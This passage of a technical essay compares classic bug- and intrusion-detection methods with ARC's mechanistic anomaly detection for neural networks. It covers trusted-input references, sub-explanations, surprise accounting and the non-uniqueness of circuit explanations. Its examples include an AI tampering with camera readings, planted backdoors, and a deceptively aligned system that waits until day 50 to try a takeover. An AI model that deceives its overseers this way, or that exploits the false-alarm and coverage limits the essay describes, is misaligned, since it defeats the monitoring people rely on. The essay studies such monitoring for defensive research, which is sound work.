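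Other rules are only likely. If one function usually follows another, the programmers may have meant the two to go together, or it may be a coincidence. The tool begins by assuming that every such rule is real, counts how often the code follows it, and ranks the exceptions by

z = (e/n − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

where n is the number of cases and e the number that follow the rule. A rule that holds in 9 of 10 cases has a z of 0. One that holds in 99 of 100 has a z of 3, and one that holds in 999 of 1,000 has a z of 10.4, so its single exception would be near the top of the list. The researchers read from the top and stopped when there were too many false alarms.

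They applied several checkers to Linux and OpenBSD, another operating system. The numbers cover only the reports they inspected.

| Rule | Errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use null pointers or repeat a check with a known result | 205 | 40 |
| Do not directly use an address supplied by a user program | 35 | 19 |
| Check the result of a function that can fail | 195 | 37 |
| Do not use memory after releasing it | 23 | 11 |
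| Follow one function with its partner, such as lock with unlock | 23 | 11 |

These results depend on most of the code being right. In one comparison, 55 Linux routines treated an address from a user program as unsafe, and the two that used it directly had security holes. If the 55 had made the mistake, a majority rule would have flagged the two correct routines. The researchers accept this risk because they believe programmers are usually right, but their own examples include mistakes that spread by copying, one of them to twenty places. In a commercial system, four pieces of code checked whether a certain routine had failed. An early version could fail but the current one could not, and later programmers had imitated the old checks.

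### A model taken from the faulty program

Other researchers applied model-based diagnosis to software directly. In *Automated debugging*, Wotawa (2017) defines the problem as finding the statement or expression that causes a failure, given the source code and a set of tests that includes at least one failing test. The statements are the components, and the system description specifies what each one computes unless it is abnormal. According to Rodler, Hofer and colleagues (2025), a tool can often extract this description automatically from the program it is debugging.

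For example, suppose a program should calculate a² − b² by multiplying a + b by a − b, but its second line has a plus where there should be a minus:

1. sum = a + b
2. diff = a + b
3. result = sum × diff

For a = 3 and b = 2, the program returns 25. A model made from its source code also predicts 25, so assuming that every line is normal leads to no contradiction. The fault appears only when somebody adds a test stating that the answer should be 5. Any of the three lines could then be faulty. A second test, with a = 4 and b = 1, should give 15. Line 3 receives 5 and 5 in both tests, so no change to how it combines "sum" and "diff" could produce both 5 and 15. This leaves lines 1 and 2. No further test of the result can separate them, because changing the plus to a minus in either line makes the program correct. A programmer would still change line 2, because its variable is called "diff".

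In hardware diagnosis, the description of the system comes from its design, and the fault is usually in one physical copy. A bug in a program is a design error, so a description extracted from the code contains the bug too. The tests have to supply the standard of correctness, but they usually give only the expected outputs for a few inputs. Mayer and Stumptner's *Model–Based Debugging using Multiple Abstract Models* therefore adds design information and partial specifications where these exist.

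With so little information about correct behavior, many suspects may remain. Mayer, Abreu and colleagues, in *Prioritising Model-Based Debugging Diagnostic Reports*, found that model-based debugging can return long lists of possible explanations with no way to rank them. They combined it with a technique that ranks parts of a program according to which tests execute them. A more detailed model can also shorten the list. In a small spreadsheet example in *On the Usage of Dependency-based Models*, a model that recorded only which cells depend on which others left six suspects, while one that included the cells' values left three. However, Rodler and colleagues report that exact models are often more than the reasoning software can handle.

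Abreu, Zoeteweij and van Gemund (2008) built their model from observed runs instead of the source code. Their method outperformed other model-based methods on a standard collection of faulty programs, partly because it allowed for components that fail only some of the time. A faulty line of code, for example, sometimes gives the right answer. The method still requires someone to decide which runs were correct.

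### From an anomaly to a fault

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why few organizations used machine learning to detect network attacks by looking for anomalies, despite years of research. One reason they gave was what they call the semantic gap. A detector shows that activity differs from past traffic, but network operators need to know what the activity means. Unfamiliar traffic may come from an attacker, new software, or a badly configured machine. Whether an activity is acceptable can also depend on local policy, since one organization may forbid file sharing that another allows. Somebody has to investigate each alarm, so even a modest rate of false alarms can make a detector impractical.

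In the 1996 sendmail results, the forwarding loop, which involved no attacker, differed from normal behavior by 2.3%, while the successful decode attack differed by only 0.3%. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag the loop. A larger deviation doesn't mean that an event is an attack, and more precise measurement would not change that.

The most serious error that Engler and colleagues describe began as a false alarm. When a certain Linux function failed, it returned an error code that looked like an ordinary pointer, so its callers had to use a special test to detect the failure. The tool flagged a caller that correctly used this test instead of checking for null. The researchers looked into why and found another caller that did check for null, and would therefore treat the error code as a valid address and corrupt memory. The alarm was useful, but it pointed to the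 wrong code, and the researchers had to understand the function to find the error.

Several of these lessons apply to trained networks. Recording a network's activations on normal inputs may capture peculiarities of those inputs, as Daikon did with the array lengths. If the network already misbehaves on some of the inputs, the misbehavior becomes part of the reference. Misuse that works through the usual mechanism will leave no anomaly, as with the attacks that Forrest and her colleagues expected to miss. But an internal change may be visible before the output goes wrong, as it was in the email program.

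Other parts of these methods depend on people having written the code. Engler and colleagues used words such as "lock", "free" and "alloc" in function names to decide which rules to look for, but neurons have no such names. They counted contradictions in the code as errors because no sensible programmer would check that a pointer is null and then use it. But in a network, two pathways that compute different things may both be useful, like the two that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The researchers could also send their findings to the Linux developers, who confirmed and fixed many of the errors. Nobody can confirm what a part of a network was meant to do, so it remains unclear whether its usual behavior is correct.

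New behavior is also easier to define in a program than in a neural network. A pair of system calls is either in the records or not, and DIDUCE can report that a line of code has run for the first time. Almost every input to a neural network produces a new set of activations, so a detector that flagged every new set would flag nearly every input. The detector needs a way to decide when two different sets of activations come from the same mechanism.

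## How does mechanistic anomaly detection turn trusted inputs into a reference?

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) proposes comparing the reasons for a network's behavior instead of its raw activations. Researchers first work out why the network behaves a certain way on inputs they trust. When the same behavior occurs on a new input, they check whether it has the same explanation.

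Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal, compared it with quality control in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. A factory may not know what a bad widget looks like, but it can measure its average widgets and reject any that are several standard deviations from the average. This works only if something measurable is wrong with the bad ones. Xu and his colleagues worry about AI systems whose bad outputs seem fine on every available measurement, so they want to look for anomalies in how a system produces its output.

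### The diamond in the vault

ARC explains the idea with a thought experiment. A network predicts very accurately what the cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show over the next hour. The owner could use the network to choose a plan for protecting the diamond, picking one for which it predicts that the cameras will still show the diamond. But the cameras would also show a diamond if a robber replaced it with a fake or fed them false images. This is measurement tampering, which makes sensors report a good result when the situation is bad. In the interview, Xu said that the diamond stands for people who are alive and well.

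ARC assumes that the owner has a set of trusted inputs, in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. On these inputs, the network predicts millions of pixels that form a diamond, with the cameras agreeing with one another and the object staying the same from frame to frame. Random pixels would practically never do this, so something in the network must account for it. If the network simulates physics in detail, the explanation might be that the image hardly changes because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes.

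Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation no longer applies, since the arrangement of atoms changed. According to ARC, even a copy exact down to the last atom would be an exception. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because the forces between them undo small disturbances, whereas in this case an enormous disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged. If a robber did something and the diamond still appeared for exactly the normal reason, ARC suggests we could define this as not stealing it.

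In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC gives a more general reason to expect tampering to involve a different mechanism. The predicted sensor readings agree on trusted inputs because all the sensors record the same world, whereas after tampering they agree because somebody designed false readings that would. ARC hopes this difference is enough to detect tampering but is not sure.

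### The function f, the trusted set D and the new input x*

The general version of the problem starts with a function f, which takes an input x and returns a number. It combines the network with some property of its output, such as how strongly the network predicts that the diamond will be visible. D is the set of trusted inputs, and E[f] is the average of f over D. For a new input x*, the value of f differs from this average by

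f(x*) − E[f]

and the question is how much of this difference is due to the reasons that explain why f varies on D.

For example, suppose f(x) = 10u(x) + 10t(x), where u and t are quantities that the network computes. On D, u varies around an average of 0.5 and t is always 0, so E[f] is 5. One new input has u = 0.9 and t = 0, and another has u = 0.5 and t = 0.4. Both give f = 9, which is 4 above the average, so the value of f alone cannot distinguish them. On the first input, the increase comes entirely from u, as does all the variation in f on D. On the second, it comes entirely from t, which never varied on D. Real networks do not come divided into such terms, and finding them takes most of the effort.

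ARC's version of anomaly detection looks for inputs that the network handles in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. In Xu's example, a network that has learned to add receives larger numbers than any in its training. If it adds them by the same algorithm, there is no mechanistic anomaly. An ordinary-looking input can be a mechanistic anomaly if it sets off a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. ARC recommends backdoors as a first test for detectors because the researchers know which inputs use the planted mechanism.

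Another of ARC's test cases uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, one cell every four steps. Two sensors report whether the cells at (25, 25) and (75, 75) are alive. In every trusted example where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has traveled from one to the other. On a new input, two separate gliders may happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. A network that predicts the sensor readings well will predict the same readings in both cases, but the detector should flag the coincidence.

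ARC hopes that the method will also work for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves other goals, which it may pursue later. Filan raised the case of a system that checks the date before every action, behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over. If training lasts only 40 days, it ends before the behavior changes. Filan suspected that day 50 would not count as an anomaly, since the system would still be following the same plan. Xu replied that an adequate explanation of the good behavior has to include the check and the fact that "before day 50" was true every time during training. On day 50 it is false, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector can raise an alarm, even if nobody knows what the system will do next. The same rule would flag a network that encounters the year 2024 for the first time, and Xu acknowledged that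 it could produce too many alarms.

### Why the explanation has to come from the weights

There are two ways to explain why the network predicts a steady image of a diamond. ARC calls an explanation teleological if it cites the network's purpose: developers trained it to match reality, and in reality the cameras show a steady image. A mechanistic explanation derives the behavior from the network's weights and the properties of its inputs. Training influences behavior only through the weights it produces, so ARC expects any behavior of the trained network to be explainable without mentioning training.

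The teleological answer, that the network was trained to match what the cameras show, is useless as a reference because it also fits the cases that the detector should catch. If a robber rigs the cameras to show a diamond, an accurate network will predict a diamond, and the teleological answer explains this prediction as well as any other prediction.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a 2025 essay by a former ARC researcher, raises the same problem for an AI system that guards the vault. If the whole explanation is that the system is competent and aims to make the cameras show a diamond, that explanation fits tampering as well as honest protection. But such explanations are hard to avoid entirely. We expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to fill the shelves, although we have no idea where they buy it. Similarly, if the system hires people to carry out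 part of its plan, a short explanation of the result will have to mention what they are trying to do. The researcher never found a clear rule for how much an explanation may rely on competence and aims. In a 2026 reply, ARC agreed that relying on such explanations would be dangerous, and added that its methods cannot guarantee that every further AI built by an aligned system will also be aligned.

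A mechanistic explanation still needs some facts about the world that can't be derived from the weights, such as what people usually ask a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an overview by one of ARC's researchers, allows these facts to be learned from samples, but it doesn't allow anyone to assume that the unseen behavior of the network, or of any part of it, resembles the behavior they have seen. For example, a low loss on 100 random inputs is not enough to conclude that the average loss is low. The rule is stricter for the network because training has adjusted its weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nature has not been adjusted in this way.

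A mechanistic explanation of behavior on D includes facts about D, such as "t is always 0" or "the date is always before day 50". A new input can violate these facts, and the detector depends on such violations. A description of the weights alone, such as "this neuron outputs max(0, a + b − 1)", would not be enough, because it holds for every input and no activation can contradict it.

ARC wants the explanation to be a heuristic argument, which is weaker than a proof and treats quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think they are related. Nobody expects to prove from the weights of a physics simulator that a diamond in the vault now will probably be there in an hour. According to *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC's plan is to define such explanations, find them for important behaviors, and check whether a particular instance of a behavior is due to a given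 explanation. Finding the explanations seemed the most likely step to fail, because there was no simple intuitive reason why it should be feasible.

The proposal therefore describes what a detector should do, without yet providing an algorithm for it. The 2026 overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's agenda, mostly on the back burner, and says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Paul Christiano, who returned to run the organization that year, still expects explanations to help developers train networks according to the causes of what they observe. But he writes in *Returning to ARC* that the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. (Researchers have meanwhile built working detectors on cruder comparisons of activations.)

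### A partial map of the computation

A simpler version of the idea doesn't use heuristic arguments. Researchers use only trusted inputs to trace which parts of the network affect its output. On a new input, the detector raises an alarm only if some other part makes an important difference to the output.

A network might have two inner units, s and c. The first, s, is 1 if the network predicts that the diamond will be safe. The second, c, is 1 if it predicts that someone will put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The output is max(s, c), where 1 means the camera will show a diamond. On trusted inputs c is always 0, so the researchers never notice it, and their map contains only the rule "output = s".

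| Situation | s | c | Actual output | Output according to the map | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Diamond stolen, no screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Diamond stolen, screen in place | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The second row needs no alarm because the owner can see from the prediction that the diamond will be gone. In the third row, the map cannot account for the output without c.

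The researchers don't need to know what s and c stand for. They could call them unit 12 and unit 40 and get the same three results. They also don't need to think of screens or any other way to fool a camera. This could make the method much easier than mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe a network's inner workings in terms that people understand. But an alarm shows only that unit 40 mattered, and somebody still has to find out why.

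Xu describes a similar procedure as a whitelist. The detector accepts every mechanism that occurred on the trusted inputs and flags the rest. People examine each flagged case, and if it is harmless, they add its mechanism to the list. DIDUCE similarly relaxed a property after each violation, but without human approval. Xu expects few false alarms as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. After a million trusted inputs, a mechanism that has not yet occurred should occur on at most about one in a million new inputs.

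This argument applies to one mechanism at a time. If there are many rare mechanisms, new ones may turn up often even though each is unlikely. With a billion equally common mechanisms, a million trusted inputs would cover at most 0.1% of them, so at least 99.9% of new inputs would raise an alarm. The false alarm rate therefore depends on how finely the detector divides the computation into mechanisms.

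### Allowing for bad reasons among the trusted inputs

A whitelist accepts anything that happened even once on the trusted inputs, which is risky if some of them contain unnoticed tampering. ARC adds that even if none of them does, tampering may have a small probability under the distribution they come from. The best explanation of why the diamond usually appears would then include tampering alongside the legitimate reasons. ARC's rule is designed to handle this without anyone having to know which reasons are legitimate.

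In the simplest case, the behavior has N possible reasons, only one of which applies at a time, and they occur with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. People prepare the trusted inputs carefully enough to be confident that all the bad reasons together account for no more than a small share, ε, of the behavior. They then call a set S of reasons "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behavior on D:

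sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

Many sets may meet this condition, and nobody knows which of them is the set of all the good reasons. The score of a new input is therefore the smallest fraction of its behavior that any of these plausibly good sets explains, and a low score raises an alarm.

If people are right about ε, the set of all the good reasons must itself be plausibly good. That set explains nothing about an input whose behavior is entirely due to a bad reason, so in this simple case the rule always gives such an input a score of 0 and detects the tampering.

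For example, if five reasons have shares that add up to 1 and ε is 0.001, a plausibly good set must explain at least 0.999 of the behavior on D.

| Reason | Share | Share explained by the other four | Can a plausibly good set omit it? | Score of an input due to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First common reason | 0.60 | 0.40 | No | 1 |
| Second common reason | 0.30 | 0.70 | No | 1 |
| Third common reason | 0.0991 | 0.9009 | No | 1 |
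| Tampering | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | Yes | 0 |
| Rare but harmless | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | Yes | 0 |

The third reason accounts for less than a tenth of the behavior, but it passes because every plausibly good set has to include it. Tampering and the rare harmless reason do not pass, because the three common reasons together explain 0.9991 of the behavior, which is enough without either. If an input's behavior were 70% due to the first reason and 30% due to tampering, its score would be 0.7.

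No other value of ε would make the detector flag the tampering and accept the harmless reason. If ε were 0.00045, a plausibly good set could omit the harmless reason but not the tampering, so the detector would flag the harmless reason and accept the tampering. If ε were 0.0003, it would accept both. The rule can separate reasons only by how common they are, and here the tampering is slightly more common than the harmless reason.

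In this example, the rule would flag 4 in 10,000 trusted inputs although they are harmless. ARC considers such false alarms mild and manageable, but describes a case where they would be a nuisance. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and the diamond appears to stay in place for a billion equally important reasons. A plausibly good set can omit any one of them, so the rule cannot distinguish an input that depends on a single reason from tampering. ARC suggests making ε smaller, which requires cleaner trusted inputs, or asking the AI for plans that rely on the reasons in roughly the usual proportions. Good plans that work in an entirely new way are a more serious problem.

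Real explanations rarely consist of separate reasons that add up, so for the general case ARC defines a sub-explanation as a subset of an explanation's mechanisms. A sub-explanation is plausibly good if it still explains 1 − ε of the behavior on D. The score of a new input is the least that any plausibly good sub-explanation explains of the behavior on that input.

In Xu's example, a camera and a scale check for a diamond that is present half the time. Both sensors detect a diamond about 50% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were unrelated, because the same diamond affects both. Suppose that, when there is no diamond, each sensor independently gives a false reading 1% of the time. Both are then wrong at once in 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.005%, of all cases, which is about 0.01% of the cases in which both detect a diamond. A sub-explanation can therefore leave out coinciding false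 readings and still explain more than 99.9% of those cases. If somebody tampers with both sensors, the sub-explanation accounts for each reading separately but not for their agreement, so the detector flags the input.

A sub-explanation can't be free to leave out anything at all. Suppose it could consist of the three common reasons "except on this input". It would still explain nearly everything on D but nothing about the new input. The same exception could be made for any input, so the detector would flag all of them. ARC wants choosing a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum, with no freedom to single out individual cases. It is an open question whether explanations of real networks divide into such terms, and whether there is only one way to divide them.

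### What an alarm means

The full adder from Reiter's theory shows how the two methods differ. Suppose O1 is an AND gate but should be an OR gate, and the engineer has no drawing of the circuit. The outgoing carry is then always 0, so the circuit adds correctly only if no more than one of its three inputs is 1. Four input combinations meet this condition, and the engineer uses them as the trusted set. On all four, the gates A1, A2 and O1 output 0.

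With inputs 1, 0, 1, A2 outputs 1 for the first time, which raises an alarm under Xu's rule about values that never changed on the trusted inputs. The alarm points to A2, which is working correctly, and not to the faulty O1, which outputs its usual 0. A good adder with the same four trusted inputs would also raise an alarm, even though its answer would be right, because A2 and O1 would both output 1 for the first time. The engineer could prevent this false alarm by trusting the good adder on all eight possible inputs, but doing the same with the faulty adder would mean accepting its wrong answers as normal.

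Without the drawing, the engineer can't know that O1 should output 1 and can only compare the circuit with its own earlier behavior. Mechanistic anomaly detection has the same limitation, because its reference comes from the network it is supposed to check. The only independent standard is people's judgment about which inputs to trust and how much tampering those inputs might contain.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate. Xu's standard response would be to take the system offline and retrain it on the flagged case. ARC points out that this may not be enough if shutting the system down would cause a disaster, or if people cannot judge the case even after looking at it closely.

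| | Reiter's consistency-based diagnosis | Mechanistic anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reference | A description of correct behavior, usually from the design | The network under examination, through its weights and its behavior on trusted inputs |
| Named parts | A fixed list of components, with a stated function for each type | Not needed; a mechanism can remain unlabeled |
| What triggers an alarm | The observations contradict the assumption that every component is normal | Some plausibly good sub-explanation fails to explain the new case |
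| What an alarm means | At least one component does not work as described, and the diagnoses name the suspects | The behavior may have an unusual cause, which can be harmful or harmless |

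## Is "the mechanism active on trusted inputs" well defined?

In the vault examples, the network's computation was already divided into mechanisms. Real networks don't come already divided, and people can divide the same computation in several ways. They have to settle at least five questions before "the mechanism active on trusted inputs" refers to a single mechanism. The table gives two possible answers to each question for the network that predicts what the vault's cameras will show.

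| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which behavior needs explaining? | The cameras show a diamond | The cameras agree with one another |
| Which inputs define the reference? | A week of ordinary days | A year that includes a power cut |
| What vocabulary may the explanation use? | Single neurons | Patterns across many neurons |
| How detailed should it be? | "Light reflects off a stable object" | The path of the light from each facet |
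| What may a sub-explanation leave out? | Whole mechanisms | Individual cases |

Any of these answers can change which inputs raise an alarm. For example, a power cut may look like an anomaly unless the trusted inputs include one, in which case whatever the network does with dark images counts as usual.

Many researchers describe a network's mechanisms as circuits, meaning sets of components and the connections between them. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions an alternative from the 1990s. Researchers studying networks that read a sentence step by step sorted the networks' activations into states, then described each network as a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves from one state to another as each new symbol arrives. Two inputs could take the same route through the states while using different neurons, so they would share a mechanism in the automaton description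 but not in the circuit description.

### An OR gate with two trusted inputs

Suppose a circuit is a single gate that computes x1 OR x2. The trusted inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), each occurring half the time, and the new input is (1,0). The output is 1, as it was on (1,1), and it comes from the same gate. But on (1,1) both input wires carried a 1, and now only one does. Whether this is the usual mechanism depends on what the detector records.

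| What the detector records | On (0,0) | On (1,1) | On (1,0) | Alarm on (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which gate produced the output | The OR gate | The OR gate | The OR gate | No |
| The gate's output | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Each wire separately | x1 = 0; x2 = 0 | x1 = 1; x2 = 1 | x1 = 1; x2 = 0 | No |
| Both wires together | 00 | 11 | 10 | Yes |

A detector that records each wire separately raises no alarm because x1 has been 1 before and x2 has been 0 before, though never at the same time.

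The circuit and the trusted inputs don't determine which row is right, because both can be the same in two buildings that need different behavior. Suppose x1 and x2 come from two smoke sensors in one room, and the output rings a bell. In all the trusted records, either both sensors went off or neither did. If only one goes off, the bell should ring, and this isn't suspicious, because the room has two sensors in case one misses the smoke. Now suppose x1 comes from a guard's desk, x2 comes from a badge reader, and the output unlocks a door. If the two signals have always arrived together, a door that unlocks on only one of them may be the first sign of a break-in.

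If the level of detail is too fine, nearly every input counts as new, as happens when a detector compares raw activations. Even if the detector records only whether each of 100 neurons is on or off, there are 2^100 possible patterns, or about 10^30, and a million trusted inputs can cover at most a million of them.

If the level is too coarse, nothing looks new. "The OR gate produced the output" is true of every input to the circuit, just as "the network multiplied its inputs by its weights" is true of every input to a network. Between these extremes, the detector could record the 100 neurons one at a time, which gives 200 possible facts such as "neuron 12 is on". Recording them in pairs gives 19,800. Recording single neurons cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values, but recording pairs creates many more chances for a false alarm.

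### What a sub-explanation may leave out

ARC's rule flags an input if some sub-explanation accounts for nearly all the trusted behavior but not for the new case. To apply it to the OR circuit, we have to decide what a sub-explanation may leave out. If the gate counts as one indivisible mechanism, any sub-explanation that accounts for the trusted behavior must include it. The gate also explains the output on (1,0), so the rule does not flag that input.

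If each wire counts as a separate mechanism, "the output is 1 because x2 is 1" is a sub-explanation. It accounts for all the trusted behavior, since x1 and x2 are always equal there, but it doesn't explain the output on (1,0), so the rule flags that input. The rule flags (0,1) for the same reason when the sub-explanation uses x1 instead.

Now suppose a sub-explanation may leave out individual inputs, as in "the OR gate, except on (1,0)". This exception loses no trusted cases, because (1,0) never occurs among them, so the rule flags (1,0). The rule accepts (1,1) only because leaving it out would lose half of the trusted cases. In effect, the rule now checks whether an input was common among the trusted inputs. Replacing the OR gate with an AND gate would give the same alarms, so the test no longer depends on the mechanism.

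With a million equally common trusted inputs, a sub-explanation could leave out any one of them and still account for nearly all the behavior, so the detector would flag even the trusted inputs.

ARC's requirement that a sub-explanation consist of terms chosen from a fixed set would rule out such exceptions, but someone has to supply that set first. For the OR circuit, the terms could be the gate or the two wires, and that choice determines whether (1,0) raises an alarm.

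### Surprise accounting

One way to choose between explanations is to measure how good they are. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes doing this in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have 10. The cost of an explanation has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

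The surprise of the explanation is the number of things in it that work out for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behavior remains once we know the explanation. A good explanation keeps the sum of the two small.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves receive the same eight inputs, and each half combines them through seven AND or OR gates into a single value. A final OR gate combines the two values. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

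Without any explanation, each output could just as well have been FALSE, so each adds 1 bit of surprise and the total is 256 bits. The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four possible pairs of inputs, so each TRUE now has a surprise of log2(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

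The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one connection of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so specifying the pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern implies that the two halves tend to have opposite values. If we treat the choice between AND and OR as random, the correlation between the halves is −1 at the inputs and halves in size with each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the probability that the final gate outputs TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125.

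Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half is now the negation of the top half, for the same reason that (NOT a) OR (NOT b) is the negation of a AND b. The final gate always receives one TRUE and one FALSE, so it always outputs TRUE.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
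|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits and saves 15.08, a net saving of only 0.08 bits. But the final explanation depends on it, so a search that discarded every pattern with little immediate benefit would never reach 23 bits. ARC knows that a better explanation is unlikely to exist because it built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and negating a copy of it to make the bottom half.

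Surprise accounting partly answers the question about detail. When a network has memorized some facts, one could explain its answers with a table of all the questions and answers. ARC would accept such a table only if no other explanation has lower total surprise. If the network uses a general rule, an explanation based on that rule may well have a lower total.

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a principle for choosing the shortest description of a set of data, but it takes the circuit as given and compares explanations of its behavior. The shortest description of the 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which doesn't explain why this particular arrangement of gates produces them.

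Choosing the explanation that uses the fewest bits does not resolve the OR example. If the gate could have been either an AND or an OR, as in ARC's circuit, the trusted behavior has no surprise even when the gate type is unknown, because both gates output 0 on (0,0) and 1 on (1,1). Specifying that the gate is an OR takes 1 bit and removes no surprise. The explanation with the fewest bits therefore omits the gate type, which determines the output on (1,0).

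### The choice of reference class

The figure of 1 bit for an OR gate also depends on what else the gate could have been. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, has conceded that considering only AND and OR gates was somewhat arbitrary. The example implicitly uses a reference class, an imagined population of circuits from which this one was drawn. In that population, each gate is an AND or an OR at random, and each connection has a NOT gate half the time. Hilton called the arbitrariness one of the obstacles to making heuristic explanations precise. A paper that ARC was then preparing explored the issue but did not resolve it.

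A different reference class can change the ranking. Suppose the imagined circuits had NOT gates on a quarter of their connections instead of half. The pattern of NOT gates would then add about 16.1 bits of surprise and still remove only 15.1. The explanation that includes the pattern would total about 108.2 bits and rank below the simpler one, which stays at 107.25. The full explanation would still be far ahead of both, at about 24 bits. So a large difference in surprise can survive a change of reference class, but a small one gives little reason to prefer one explanation over another.

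A circuit of logic gates has at least some natural candidates for its reference class. It is much less clear what population a trained language model should be compared with. Hilton said that ARC would also like to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, and perhaps some that do not correspond to any precise probability distribution.

### How many explanations fit one network?

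Most researchers judge an explanation of a network by whether it passes certain tests, not by counting bits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes those tests. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. Their main example computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

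In one approach, the researchers started with the network's parts. They tested every selection of neurons and connections to see whether it could compute exclusive-or without the rest of the network, and 85 circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

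In the other approach, they started with two algorithms that build exclusive-or from simpler gates, and looked for neurons that could act as each intermediate gate. To test a candidate, they swapped activations between inputs, as InterpBench does during training, and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 ways of assigning gates to neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

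A neuron from another of their networks shows how such different readings are possible. Its activation is highest when the input is (0,0), lower for (0,1) and (1,0), and lowest for (1,1). To read the neuron as a logic gate, we have to choose a boundary above which its activation counts as 1. With a boundary of 0.321, only (0,0) gives 1, so the neuron is a NOR gate. With a boundary of −0.003, every input except (1,1) gives 1, so it is a NAND gate.

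The choice would matter to an anomaly detector. Suppose the trusted inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), as in the OR example, and the new input is (1,0). Under the NAND reading, the neuron does what it did on (0,0), and under the NOR reading, it does what it did on (1,1). Its raw activation, however, differs from its activation on either trusted input.

Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with the network's parts, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way of assigning an algorithm's gates to neurons.

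Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline leveled off after four gates. Among 100 networks trained on unequal mixtures of the four inputs, those with more unbalanced mixtures tended to have more perfect circuits. This complicates a method that relies on trusted inputs, since real inputs are rarely balanced.

These are toy networks, and nobody can enumerate all the circuits in a large one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits when they searched its last few layers. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network must have at least that many. They accept that larger models may behave differently but argue that somebody would have to show why the problem should disappear.

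Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. The researchers also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. Small differences in surprise raise a similar problem.

For some purposes, it may not matter whether the mechanism is well defined. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may also accept any explanation that works.

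Anomaly detection does not strictly need a unique explanation either. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in a list of proposed experiments on mechanistic anomaly detection, note that there may be many ways to explain trusted behavior, some of them useless for finding anomalies. Like ARC, they suggest searching for any explanation that works on the trusted inputs and fails on the new one. But a harmless input then passes only if every explanation the search considers also works on it, so including more explanations makes false alarms more likely. Méloux's experiments suggest that the usual tests exclude too few explanations.

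### Translating activations into any algorithm

The tests that start with an algorithm rely on causal abstraction. A network implements an algorithm in this sense if we can translate the network's activations into the algorithm's intermediate values so that changing the activations affects the network's output in the same way that changing the corresponding values affects the algorithm's output. Jenner and colleagues consider causal abstraction a reasonable candidate for defining a network's "reasons", though probably less general than heuristic arguments.

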